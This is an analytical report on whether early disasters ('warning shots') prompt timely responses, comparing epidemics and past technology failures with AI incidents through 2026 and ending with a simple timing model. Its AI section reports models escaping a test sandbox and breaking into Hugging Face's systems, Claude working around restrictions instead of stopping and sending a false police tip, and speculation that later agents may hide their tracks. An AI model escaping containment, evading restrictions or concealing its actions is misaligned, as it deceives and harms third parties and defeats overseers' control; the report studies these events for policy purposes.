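Epidemics aren't a technology, but governments usually face several small ones before a very large one. *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the UK's public inquiry into COVID-19, gives figures for four recent outbreaks. The last column shows the share of known cases who died or, for COVID-19, the share of all infected people who died.

| Outbreak | Deaths worldwide | Share who died |
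|---|---|---|
| SARS, 2002–2003 | 774 | 9.6% |
| Influenza, 2009–2010 | About 284,000 | 0.01–0.02% |
| MERS, from 2012 | 866 | 34.3% |
| COVID-19, from 2019 | About 22 million | 0.67–1.18% |

The influenza killed several hundred times as many people as SARS, but the places hit by SARS seem to have taken SARS much more seriously. People may be less frightened by deaths spread thinly across the world than by a disease that kills one in ten patients at the local hospital.

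SARS, MERS and COVID-19 are all caused by coronaviruses, so each outbreak was fairly good practice for the next. *How previous epidemics enable timelier COVID-19 responses* (Tsuei, 2020) notes that soon after SARS, Taiwan passed a law allowing its government to set up a single command centre in an epidemic. South Korea learned mainly from MERS, which killed 38 people there after a returning traveller brought it into hospitals in 2015. The government then made a series of policy changes, according to Our World in Data's *Emerging COVID-19 success story*. When COVID-19 arrived, officials responded early and aggressively, and people who remembered MERS were willing to wear masks and cooperate with contact tracers.

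The United Kingdom had one confirmed case of SARS and no deaths, but it still identified the right lessons. An exercise in June 2003 showed the need for contact tracing, quarantine, protective equipment and spare hospital capacity. In 2005 the Health Protection Agency reported that tracing and isolating people had controlled SARS elsewhere without a vaccine or a rapid test. Hallett concludes that the country would have been better prepared for COVID-19 if it had acted on these lessons.

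*Reviewing the History of Pandemic Influenza* credits the improved response to the next pandemic, in 2009, to preparations prompted by SARS and the fear of bird flu. But the 2009 virus turned out to be mild, and *The Legacy of the Pandemic Preparedness Regime* finds that officials ultimately set their plans aside because the plans required them to act as if the crisis were severe.

Hallett thinks the mild pandemic to some extent lulled the British governments into a false sense of security. A 2010 review called their response proportionate and effective, but warned that a more severe virus would probably have overwhelmed public health staff sooner. The 2011 national strategy assumed that a new influenza virus almost certainly could not be contained, and concentrated on coping with the deaths, which could have reached 837,500 in a population the size of Britain's in 2020. After the 2013 to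 2016 Ebola outbreak, the health service in England set up specialist centres for dangerous airborne diseases, but they normally had eight beds in total.

A 2016 exercise exposed large gaps in the UK's pandemic plans. By June 2020, officials had completed only 8 of its 22 recommendations, according to the BBC's *How the UK planned for the wrong pandemic*. One reason was that they were also preparing for a no-deal Brexit. The UK stopped community testing for COVID-19 in spring 2020, just as the disease was spreading quickly. Taiwan, South Korea and Singapore had used their experience of SARS and MERS to plan for expanding such testing rapidly.

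A mild pandemic doesn't have to make planners complacent. The American *Community Mitigation Guidelines to Prevent Pandemic Influenza* (2017) sensibly concluded from the 2009 flu pandemic that nobody can predict the next virus, so plans have to be broad and flexible. But putting this in a planning document evidently wasn't enough, because by the end of 2020 the United States had recorded more COVID-19 deaths than any other country.

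International efforts also slowed after SARS. In 2005, governments agreed on stronger International Health Regulations, a binding commitment to build systems for finding and stopping outbreaks, but Prevent Epidemics' *Preparedness for global health threats* reports that progress between 2007 and 2014 was slow. *Lessons from COVID-19 on the role of the state and the market* reports that funding for SARS tests and vaccines disappeared as soon as the virus receded, although tests designed for SARS could also detect COVID-19 antibodies. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *COVID-19* concludes that the initiatives prompted by SARS, influenza, Ebola and MERS fell far short of what the world needed.

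### Did earlier epidemics help against COVID-19?

Several researchers have compared countries statistically to see whether experience of SARS or MERS made a difference to how they handled COVID-19. Tsuei used 846 policies from 178 health systems to measure how quickly governments acted. On average, a first policy came about 54 days after the World Health Organization (WHO) announced the mysterious pneumonia on 5 January 2020. Places that had recorded any cases of SARS, MERS, Ebola or the 2009 influenza acted roughly 6 to 10 days earlier on travel, distancing and surveillance. If infections double every four days, a government that acts eight days earlier faces a quarter as many infections when it acts.

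The finding is fragile, however. It largely disappeared when Tsuei also accounted for the time since the last epidemic, though only 52 health systems had the data for that test. It also weakened when Tsuei excluded the 2009 influenza. Neither the number of past cases nor how recent they were made a clear difference. Tsuei adds that governments with experience of epidemics may simply have reported their policies to the WHO more promptly.

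*A Note on Long-Run Persistence of Public Health Outcomes in Pandemics* (Lin and Meissner, 2020) measured how fast deaths grew in 22 countries during the five weeks after the first COVID-19 death. Growth was slower in countries where SARS had killed a larger share of the population (p = 0.003), but faster in countries where the influenza of 1918 to 1920 had killed a larger share (p = 0.029). Many of the officials and doctors who had dealt with SARS were still working when COVID-19 arrived 17 years later, but none who had dealt with the 1918 influenza were. Whatever had made some countries do badly in 1918 may also still have been affecting them.

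*The determinants of COVID-19 morbidity and mortality across countries* (Chang, Chang and colleagues, 2022) compared weekly cases and deaths in up to 99 countries over the rest of 2020. After allowing for about twenty other characteristics, including population, income, age and tourism, a country one standard deviation higher on the paper's measure of SARS cases had roughly 30 percent fewer COVID-19 cases and deaths. Experience of SARS was the third most important characteristic in explaining differences in COVID-19 case numbers.

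All three studies found what a learning effect would predict, but SARS mostly struck a few neighbouring places in East Asia, which have other things in common that could also explain the results. Lin and Meissner's result held up when they controlled for region, collectivism and Confucian tradition, but 22 countries are too few to separate many explanations. Chang and colleagues describe their own results as correlations. Together with the laws and plans that Taiwan and South Korea adopted, the studies make it fairly likely that SARS and MERS helped, but they don't establish by how much.

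### Virus research after COVID-19

In *Will there be warning shots?*, Yudkowsky and Soares use COVID-19 as an example of a wasted warning. Before the pandemic, some experts were worried about gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more infectious or deadly. Researchers still disagree about whether the COVID-19 virus escaped from a laboratory. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a small chance that such work had killed millions should have been enough to ban the riskiest experiments, since few scientists do them and the benefits have been negligible. In August 2025 they found that this research was continuing around the world with few restrictions.

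Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge in a note that the United States seemed inclined to stop funding gain-of-function research. President Trump had signed an executive order on 5 May 2025 that ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China and Iran. It also suspended federal funding for such research in the United States until officials had written a new policy. So the pandemic did contribute to a restriction, but only after five years, and the suspension didn't apply to privately funded research. There was no matching international agreement, so Yudkowsky and Soares were right that COVID-19 hadn't led to a worldwide ban, but American policy had changed more than their main text suggests.

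Much smaller incidents had once produced a faster response. In 2014 dozens of American government laboratory workers were potentially exposed to live anthrax, and other safety failures came to light soon afterwards. Nobody died, but that October, about four months after the anthrax incident, the government paused funding for experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause in December 2017, two years before COVID-19 appeared.

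One likely reason for the difference is that nobody disputed what had happened in 2014. The origin of COVID-19 became a political argument, and people's opinions on laboratory safety became part of it. A disaster that AI might or might not have caused could politicize AI safety in the same way, even if it killed far more people than an accident with an obvious cause.

### How long the responses took

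The table counts new rules and institutions. Officials stopped the immediate danger much sooner in some cases, for example by grounding the Comet or seizing the poisonous elixir.

| Failure | New rule or institution | Approximate time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory accidents, 2014 | US pause on funding risky virus experiments | 4 months |
| Chernobyl | Two international conventions | 5 months |
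| Sulfanilamide | Proof of safety before sale | 8 months |
| Three Mile Island | Industry safety institute | 9 months |
| Thalidomide | Proof of effectiveness and formal approval | 11 months |
| SARS | Stronger International Health Regulations | 2 years |
| Comet | New rule on fatigue tests | 2½ years |
| COVID-19 | US suspension of funding for risky virus research | 5 years |

None of the eight responses was in place two months after the failure, but five took less than a year. The maturity of the technology doesn't explain the differences very well. Drug regulation in 1937 was primitive and nuclear power in 1986 was well established, but both responses were quick, partly because somebody had already written much of the text. The Comet rule took longer because investigators first had to discover a cause that nobody had suspected.

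The responses that lasted longest created permanent duties, such as reviewing every new drug or inspecting every power station. Responses that depended on continued funding or political interest, such as SARS research and Sweden's nuclear phase-out, were more likely to fade.

### How far the comparison reaches

These few cases are famous partly because of how they turned out, and a different selection could give a different impression. In 1972 a cargo door blew off a DC-10 airliner over Canada, and the crew managed to land. The manufacturer and the regulator agreed to an informal repair programme. In 1974 the same kind of door failed on another DC-10 near Paris, killing 346 people. Someone who chose the DC-10 instead of the Comet might conclude that the aircraft industry ignores early warnings.

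We also cannot know what would have happened without each disaster. Congress might have passed a drug law in 1938 anyway, and engineers were starting to require more fatigue tests in 1953, before the Elba crash.

The choice of comparison also matters for AI. In *How will the world respond to "AI x-risk warning shots"*, Kidd (2022) asks whether COVID-19 and the bombing of Hiroshima are fair guides to how governments would respond to a warning about AI, and whether an event like Hiroshima leads by default to programmes of strategic deterrence. The Soviet Union sped up its own bomb project after Hiroshima. A disaster that showed how powerful AI had become might likewise make some governments want more of it, unlike a disaster caused by a faulty airliner or a poisonous medicine.

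These technologies also changed much more slowly than AI does now. The Boeing 707 entered service in 1958, more than four years after the Comet crashes, and people designed it at a pace they could control. The Comet played no part in designing its successors, and a fuselage can't detect that it is being tested in a water tank and behave differently. Viruses do evolve, and COVID-19 spread much more easily than SARS partly because people could pass it on before they had symptoms. Epidemics may therefore be the closest of these comparisons, and they are also the case in which governments most often failed to use the lessons of one outbreak to protect against the next.

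Finally, people could try again after each of these disasters. Investigators of the Elba crash missed the cause and 21 more people died, but the investigators got another chance to find it. Even after Chernobyl, hundreds of other reactors were running and many engineers could improve them. These cases are therefore useful evidence about disasters that people survive, but no accident record includes a disaster that killed everyone who could have investigated it.

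## How people have responded to AI incidents so far

AI has its own short record of accidents, misuse and misbehaviour. Most of these incidents did little harm compared with the imagined hospital failure, but they are the only direct evidence of how people respond to early AI incidents.

### Eight conditions for a successful warning

*Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, which appeared on the LessWrong forum in 2026, sets out eight conditions that an event has to meet before it leads to effective action:

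- Likely: the event has to happen at all.
- Timely: it happens while people can still prevent a catastrophe.
- Visceral: it makes a strong impression.
- Sudden: it happens quickly enough for people to share a single moment of alarm.
- Unexpected: it goes well beyond what people had thought plausible.
- Attributed to AI: people believe that AI caused it, rightly or wrongly.
- Backlash: people want less AI development as a result, not more.
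- Response available: somebody has a good policy ready, and advocates in a position to push for it.

If an event had an 80 percent chance of meeting each of the eight conditions, and the conditions were independent, it would have about a 17 percent chance of meeting them all. The real chance would be higher because the conditions tend to occur together (a sudden event is more likely to be unexpected, for instance). Still, the list helps explain the paper's view that there may never be a successful warning shot.

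In 2015, hackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours. In 2021, criminals locked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, which then shut its pipeline as a precaution. The second attack did no physical damage, but drivers queued for petrol across the southeastern United States and the White House got involved. The paper concludes that disruption to daily life impresses people more than technical sophistication does. Americans may also have paid more attention to an attack on an American company.

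The framework is harder to apply to past events. Anything that has happened meets the first condition, and nobody can judge the second without knowing when transformative AI will arrive. Backlash is also so close to the outcome the framework is meant to predict that anyone grading a past event already partly knows that outcome.

### Two car accidents

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian, partly because its designers hadn't allowed for people crossing outside marked crossings. The safety driver was distracted by her phone.

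Uber stopped its road tests within a day of the crash, and Arizona's governor suspended the company's permission to test there after eight days. Nine months after the crash, Uber was testing again in Pittsburgh, and its rival Waymo had opened a commercial taxi service in Arizona. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days later, partly because officials said Cruise had not initially shown them the footage of the dragging. Cruise disputed this but later admitted giving federal regulators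 a false report. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

Officials in both states acted within weeks because they could withdraw permission they had already given. In each state they acted against only one company's cars, which was reasonable because the faults lay in that company's software and supervision. Waymo kept operating in San Francisco after Cruise stopped. Neither accident led to limits on frontier AI, and it's hard to see why either should have, since we can learn so little about more general systems from driverless cars.

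### Hackers with AI, and a model held back

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used Claude in a largely autonomous spying campaign. According to ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), the hackers targeted about 30 companies and government agencies around the world, and Anthropic thought they very likely belonged to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work. The company closed the hackers' accounts and warned their targets, but the public did not learn of the campaign until about two months after Anthropic detected it.

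Within two weeks of the disclosure, a committee of the US House of Representatives asked Dario Amodei to testify, but no law followed. In its report, Anthropic justified the continued release of models that hackers can use like this by saying that the same abilities make Claude crucial for defending against such attacks. The framework predicts that people will respond to AI-assisted hacking in this way, by buying more AI.

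In April 2026, before anyone had been hurt, Anthropic restricted its new Claude Mythos Preview because of a leap in its hacking ability. It gave the model only to selected organizations so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

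On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Three days later, the US government issued the order that took Anthropic's best models off the market. The order barred foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using the models, according to the German broadcaster DW. It ended on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* (2026).

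This response was much faster than any of the responses to disasters in other technologies, and no disaster had prompted it. Officials acted because of what the models could do, but they restricted only access to the models, not further development.

Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that the Trump administration required companies to limit the cybersecurity capabilities of American models before releasing them. As an unintended result, Hugging Face couldn't use OpenAI's or Anthropic's frontier models to defend itself when AI agents attacked it in July, and had to use Chinese models instead.

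### The Hugging Face attack

The attack on Hugging Face is the closest thing so far to a test of the framework with frontier models. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills when they escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's chief executive called the attack "very weird and unprecedented", according to CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack* (2026). Within weeks, Anthropic and Meta disclosed intrusions by their own models.

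Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its own models as the cause on 21 July. People might never have heard of the escape if the models had attacked only OpenAI's computers.

OpenAI said it changed its policies because of the incident. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident a "warning shot" for the company and the world. The company introduced stricter alignment requirements throughout a model's development, tighter isolation during tests and much more monitoring. It also quarantined the model mainly responsible and delayed some frontier training. Unlike the responses to the car accidents, these measures apply to frontier models still in development. However, OpenAI also cites the abilities of its forthcoming Astra model as a reason for stronger safeguards, so it might have introduced some of them anyway.

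The attack also prompted Amodei's September call for a slowdown, but he said that no incident had prompted Anthropic's training delay in November.

Ajeya Cotra helped investigate the Hugging Face attack for METR and Redwood Research. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) judges it a major warning shot and possibly the last clear one, because later groups of agents may be better at covering their tracks and companies may learn to hide such problems.

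Others drew different conclusions from the incident. The chip company Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 organizations to build open AI security tools. Platformer regards the alliance mostly as a lobbying effort for open models. An article in Lawfare, which covers law and national security, argues that OpenAI turned the crisis to its advantage, because warning people that its AI is dangerous also advertises the AI's power. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates dismissed the debate about shutting down AI, saying that models can't yet seize computers and resist being switched off.

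### A bill that may not cover its own example

Members of Congress had already drafted two AI bills when the break-in became public on 16 July. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, had introduced a bill on reporting AI incidents in late June, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, he and the Democrat Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The posted draft of that bill is dated 13 July, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026).

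*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), an announcement from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, presents the bill as a response to the Hugging Face attack and to the government's improvised use of export law against Anthropic's models in June. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow or stop them, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. A company that defied an emergency order could pay $20 million a day.

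But the bill might not have applied to the Hugging Face attack. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers systems offered to other people and excludes incidents during structured testing. The attack began during a test and involved a model that OpenAI hadn't released. The bill also requires that an operator offering the system to others earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Even a dangerous model wouldn't meet that threshold if nobody outside the company could buy it.

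Congress could correct the bill by adding internal models and tests. If it passed the bill unchanged, people might wrongly believe it had dealt with the problem revealed in July.

The other responses in Washington were slower or weaker. The president's technology adviser received a briefing and was monitoring the situation, according to *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*. The Senate took seven weeks to start asking questions. On 10 September, Republican Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI, and Democrat Chris Van Hollen asked the company to give federal security agencies information about its models. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach* (2026) suggests that lawmakers were also reacting to Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had resigned that week with a warning about existential risk.

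The same week, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and to pause advanced development until a federal regulator had written safety rules. *Will there be warning shots?* predicted that an incident caused by a weak AI would probably not lead to measures against superintelligence. Sanders's bill partly goes against this, but it is only a proposal, and the prediction concerned a disaster, which would put far more pressure on Congress.

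Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that by mid-September Congress was still far from agreeing on safeguards and President Trump still opposed regulation. That month the Senate blocked another bill to require a shutdown mechanism, according to Giella's *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (2026). Having a bill ready evidently wasn't enough to get it passed when nobody had died. The AI Kill Switch Act was still in committee in late November, four months after its introduction, whereas the Patriot Act became law 45 days after the September 11 attacks.

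### The false police tip

Failures can also go unnoticed for a long time. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, which marked it as spam. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report the false tip, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026).

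Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. That policy, which also cites specific incidents, went further than repairing one model. It changed how the company tests AI but did not limit what the company builds.

The delay is a reason to doubt the response schedules considered earlier, which assumed that people would notice a disaster within minutes. Hospital staff would certainly notice 3,000 deaths, but they might miss the small failures beforehand that could have served as warnings.

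### Has a mid-sized disaster already happened?

None of these incidents qualifies. The two car accidents killed one person and seriously injured another, and the frontier models' intrusions caused no harm comparable to hundreds of deaths. The best candidate is a theft from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, in late October 2026. The thieves took about $6.3 billion, and the FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft...* (2026).

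The US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $13.7 million in 2024. At that rate, the theft equals about 460 deaths, more than Bensinger's minimum of around 300. But this overstates the harm, because stolen money still exists, unlike a destroyed power station, and losing savings is not as bad as dying.

It's also doubtful that AI caused the theft. Futurism (2026) reported that Binance's investigation found months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argues that Binance's AI tool was the only new element and that the thieves could have done everything else without AI. If Segal is right, this was mostly an ordinary theft in which the thieves got in through an AI tool. The amount stolen is more than six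 times California's $1 billion threshold, but that threshold applies only to particular kinds of incident, such as a frontier model carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

The theft was large enough to be a mid-sized disaster by one measure. But the case for attributing it to AI is weak, so it would be a poor guide to what happens after a disaster that everyone blames on AI.

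### Harm that grows gradually

On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the agency found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and said good security practice would stop nearly all of them.

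Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). At that rate, a 30-day month would bring about 1,560 reports, more than seven times the spring level. Many of the breaches probably involved AI, but nobody has established how many. On 5 December, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October.

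A rise like this could do as much harm as a disaster without looking like one. Suppose 1,000 companies each lose $5 million to AI-assisted attacks over a year. The total would be $5 billion, but each loss would be a minor story in a local newspaper, and none would meet legal thresholds that count single incidents. The suicides that families have blamed on chatbots in lawsuits against AI companies have also happened one at a time.

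The framework's suddenness condition is meant to account for people's failure to react to gradual change, as in the story of the frog in slowly heated water. One of the framework's examples is armed drones, which went from dropping tear gas to hunting soldiers without any single step causing worldwide alarm. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI said it expected such attacks "to become more commonplace", according to *OpenAI models autonomously hacked into different AI company* (Rowe, 2026). That is probably an honest forecast, but it also makes the next attack less surprising. Users similarly came to regard Sydney's threats as part of its character.

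The grades below are rough judgements on five of the eight conditions. They leave out the first two conditions, for the reasons given above, and the condition about whether a policy was ready.

| Event | Visceral | Sudden | Unexpected | Blamed on AI | Backlash against frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe death, 2018 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| Cruise crash, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
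| Spying campaign, 2025 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Little |
| Mythos Preview, 2026 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Some |
| Hugging Face attack, 2026 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Some |
| Unintended website actions, 2026 | No | No | Partly | Yes | Little |
| Binance theft, 2026 | Partly | Yes | Partly | Disputed | Unclear |
| Rise in attacks, autumn 2026 | No | No | No | Partly | Unclear |

No event so far has both had an obvious victim and surprised people who study frontier AI. The events with obvious victims involved cars, and the ones that surprised those people hurt almost nobody. This may explain the lack of a single moment of alarm, at least until this autumn, better than gradual growth does. The Hugging Face attack was sudden and alarmed the industry and some legislators, but it gave most people no reason to change their daily routines.

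People can also become alarmed about the wrong event. In November, outages disrupted email, air travel and banking in the United States. Giella writes that the outages increased concern that AI was leaving institutions vulnerable, but the director of national intelligence said an investigation had found no cyberattack. People who had blamed AI may remember the outages as another false alarm.

### What the polls can test

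Americans remain worried about AI, which suggests that contained incidents have not generally reassured the public. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a poll published on 8 October, 64 percent of US adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and only 8 percent said too slowly. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) compares five surveys and finds more negative than positive views in each. It includes a September poll by Quinnipiac University in which 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

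These polls are strong evidence that early incidents haven't made the American public complacent overall, but they don't rule out a smaller effect. People might have been even more worried if the Hugging Face attack had ended badly, and the managers who decide whether to release a model might have become more confident while the public became less so. Most of the near-miss experiments described earlier tested particular decisions, such as whether to buy insurance, rather than general opinions of a technology.

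The polls also don't show that incidents caused the concern. People may be thinking of their jobs, their children's schoolwork or faked videos in the election campaign. Earlier Pew Research Center surveys point to another cause, the release of ChatGPT, which also alarmed Holly Elmore. The share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38 percent in 2022 to 52 percent in 2023, after ChatGPT came out. It barely moved in the two years after the Cruise crash, and was 50 percent in 2025. Pew asked a different question from AP-NORC, so the figures don't form a single trend.

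A better test would be to ask the same people the same question shortly before and after an incident. Suppose the share who thought AI was developing too fast rose from 60 to 68 percent between early July and early August among people who heard about the Hugging Face attack, and stayed the same among everyone else. That would be fairly good evidence that the attack worried people, though people who follow the news might also have seen other alarming stories that month.

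Opinion of AI also varies between countries that hear about many of the same incidents. Ipsos's *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous. An incident that increased support for a slowdown in the United States might therefore have much less effect in Asia.

Strong public support hasn't yet produced a law. Rep. Ted Lieu's office cites polling by the AI Policy Institute in which 86 percent of voters supported requiring a guaranteed ability to shut AI systems down. The figure may exaggerate how much voters care, because the institute favours AI regulation and agreeing with a pollster takes little effort. Public support will matter more if politicians think voters will punish them for doing nothing. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Lieu joins the party's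 House leadership in January. Trump said before the election that he would veto Democratic bills if his party lost, but several of the AI bills also have Republican sponsors.

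## Weighing the effects together: a simple model and forecasters' estimates

An early incident leaves more time to respond, but lessons from a late one are more likely to apply to the most dangerous systems. If both matter, the most useful incident might come somewhere in between. The formula below illustrates this trade-off. It was invented for this report, and its inputs are guesses.

### The best timing for a lesson

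Let t be the time remaining, in years, when the incident happens. The incident's benefit, b(t), ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 means its lessons applied fully to the most dangerous systems and people finished acting on them in time.

b(t) = exp(−kt) × (1 − exp(−(t − L)/m)) if t is greater than L, and 0 otherwise

The first part is how relevant the lessons still are at the end. They lose relevance at a rate k as AI progresses, or about 26 percent a year if k is 0.3 and 63 percent if k is 1. The second part is the share of reforms that people complete in time. It depends on L, the delay before people start to act, and m, the average time a reform takes after that. People complete 63 percent of the reforms in the first m years after the delay and 86 percent in the first 2m years.

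An incident that happens slightly earlier gives people time to complete more reforms, but its lessons are further out of date by the end. At the best timing, t*, these two effects cancel out:

(1/m) × exp(−(t* − L)/m) = k × (1 − exp(−(t* − L)/m))

Rearranging gives exp((t* − L)/m) = 1 + 1/(km), and therefore

t* = L + m ln(1 + 1/(km))

The benefit at that point is exp(−kt*)/(1 + km). The table gives results for five sets of guesses.

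| Assumptions | Best time remaining | Benefit then | Benefit with 10 years left | With 2 years left | With 2 months left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case: k = 0.3, L = 1, m = 2 | 3.0 years | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Lessons fade faster: k = 1 | 1.8 years | 0.05 | Almost 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| People act sooner: L = 0.25 | 2.2 years | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0 |
| Lessons last much longer: k = 0.03 | 6.7 years | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.37 | 0 |
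| Policy is ready: L and m are one month each | 4.7 months | 0.87 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

In the baseline case, the best time for an incident is about three years before the point of no return, and even then people get only about a quarter of the possible benefit. If lessons fade faster, the best time is closer to that point and the benefit almost disappears. Starting to act nine months sooner helps, but not much.

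The fourth row might describe a broad institutional rule, such as the American drug-safety law of 1938, which was still useful against thalidomide more than twenty years later. For a lesson this durable, an incident ten years ahead is about twice as useful as one two years ahead. In the starting case, which is closer to a technical fix, the earlier incident is less than a quarter as useful as the later one. An early disaster could therefore be more useful than a late one for building institutions, but less useful for engineering.

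The last row describes something like Barnett and Scher's Off Switch, which would let governments stop dangerous AI development within weeks. This is the only row in which an incident two months before the end helps. But a halt is only one kind of reform, and restarting development safely would still take years of safety research.

Slow reforms can't push the best timing back indefinitely. However large m is, t* is less than L + 1/k, which is 4.3 years in the starting case. With a one-year delay, ten years can be the best timing only if k is below about 0.11.

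### If progress speeds up

The formula treats every year alike, although AI may change far more in the last year than in the first. Suppose that the pace of progress doubles every year and ends at about ten steps a year, as in the earlier illustration of accelerating progress, and that a lesson has a 95 percent chance of surviving each step. A lesson learned three years before the end has to survive about 13 steps, which gives it a 51 percent chance of lasting. For a lesson learned ten years before the end, the figures are about 15 steps and 47 percent.

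The earlier incident therefore loses very little relevance and gives people seven more years to act. With the same delay and reform time as in the starting case, its benefit is 0.46, compared with 0.32 for the incident three years before the end. The result of about three years depends on fairly steady progress. If most of the change happens quickly near the end, an early incident looks considerably better, unless the last few steps change AI so much that hardly any earlier lessons still apply.

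### When reassurance outweighs the lesson

So far the incident can only help. But people might repair the fault, conclude that they can handle AI accidents and take fewer precautions than before. Let q be the chance of this reaction and c the harm it does, on the same scale as b. The expected effect on existential risk is then

(1 − q) × b(t) − q × c

Suppose q is 30 percent and c is 0.2, so that the harm from reassurance is a fifth of the good a perfect response would do. In the starting case, an incident three years ahead scores 0.12, and an incident ten years ahead scores −0.03. An incident two months ahead scores −0.06, because nobody has time to use the lesson. If lessons fade at the faster rate, the score is negative no matter when the incident happens.

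The total is positive only if q, the chance of reassurance, is below b/(b + c). This threshold is 56 percent for the incident three years ahead and 20 percent for the one ten years ahead.

In reality, q and c probably vary with the date as well. An early accident with a simple fix seems more likely to reassure people than a late one caused by misalignment. A late disaster could also do harm by speeding up the race between developers, as in Tan's model, and c could include that harm.

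The deaths in the disaster itself matter whatever happens to later risk. Suppose that a score of 1 would lower the chance of human extinction by 5 percentage points. The incident that scores 0.12 would then prevent about 48 million deaths on average, out of 8 billion people. At the faster rate of fading, the best-timed incident scores −0.02 and would cause about 9 million deaths on average. The 3,000 deaths in the hospital disaster look negligible beside either figure, but changing one guess switches the larger estimate from deaths prevented to deaths caused. And if AI never threatened humanity's survival, the patients' deaths would be most of the disaster's effect.

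### Bensinger's guesses

Rob Bensinger stressed that his 2022 estimates were unstable. He gave a 12 percent chance to any warning shot of the size he had in mind, 6 percent to one more than six years before AI destroys or saves the world, and 10 percent to one within the last six years. The last two sum to more than 12 percent, so some futures must contain both. If the figures are exact, 4 percent of futures have both, 2 percent have only an early warning shot and 6 percent have only a late one. The chance of a late warning shot would then be 67 percent if there had been an early one and about 6 percent if there hadn't.

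He also guessed what an early warning shot would do. He imagined a world where AGI is due in 2050 and has a 1 percent chance of going well, then added a warning shot in 2023. He gave an 85 percent chance that it would have no major effect, a 12 percent chance that it would make the situation much worse and a 3 percent chance that it would make the situation much better.

Bensinger's conclusion that a warning shot with a major effect would probably be harmful follows from his numbers, but whether it is harmful on average also depends on the size of the possible gains and losses. When the chance of success is only 1 percent, a warning shot can lower it by at most 1 percentage point. A 12 percent chance of losing that whole point lowers the chance of success by 0.12 points on average. A 3 percent chance of improvement offsets this if "much better" means a gain of 4 points, from 1 percent to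 5 percent. Someone as pessimistic as Bensinger therefore has less to lose from a disruptive event than someone who thinks things are going well.

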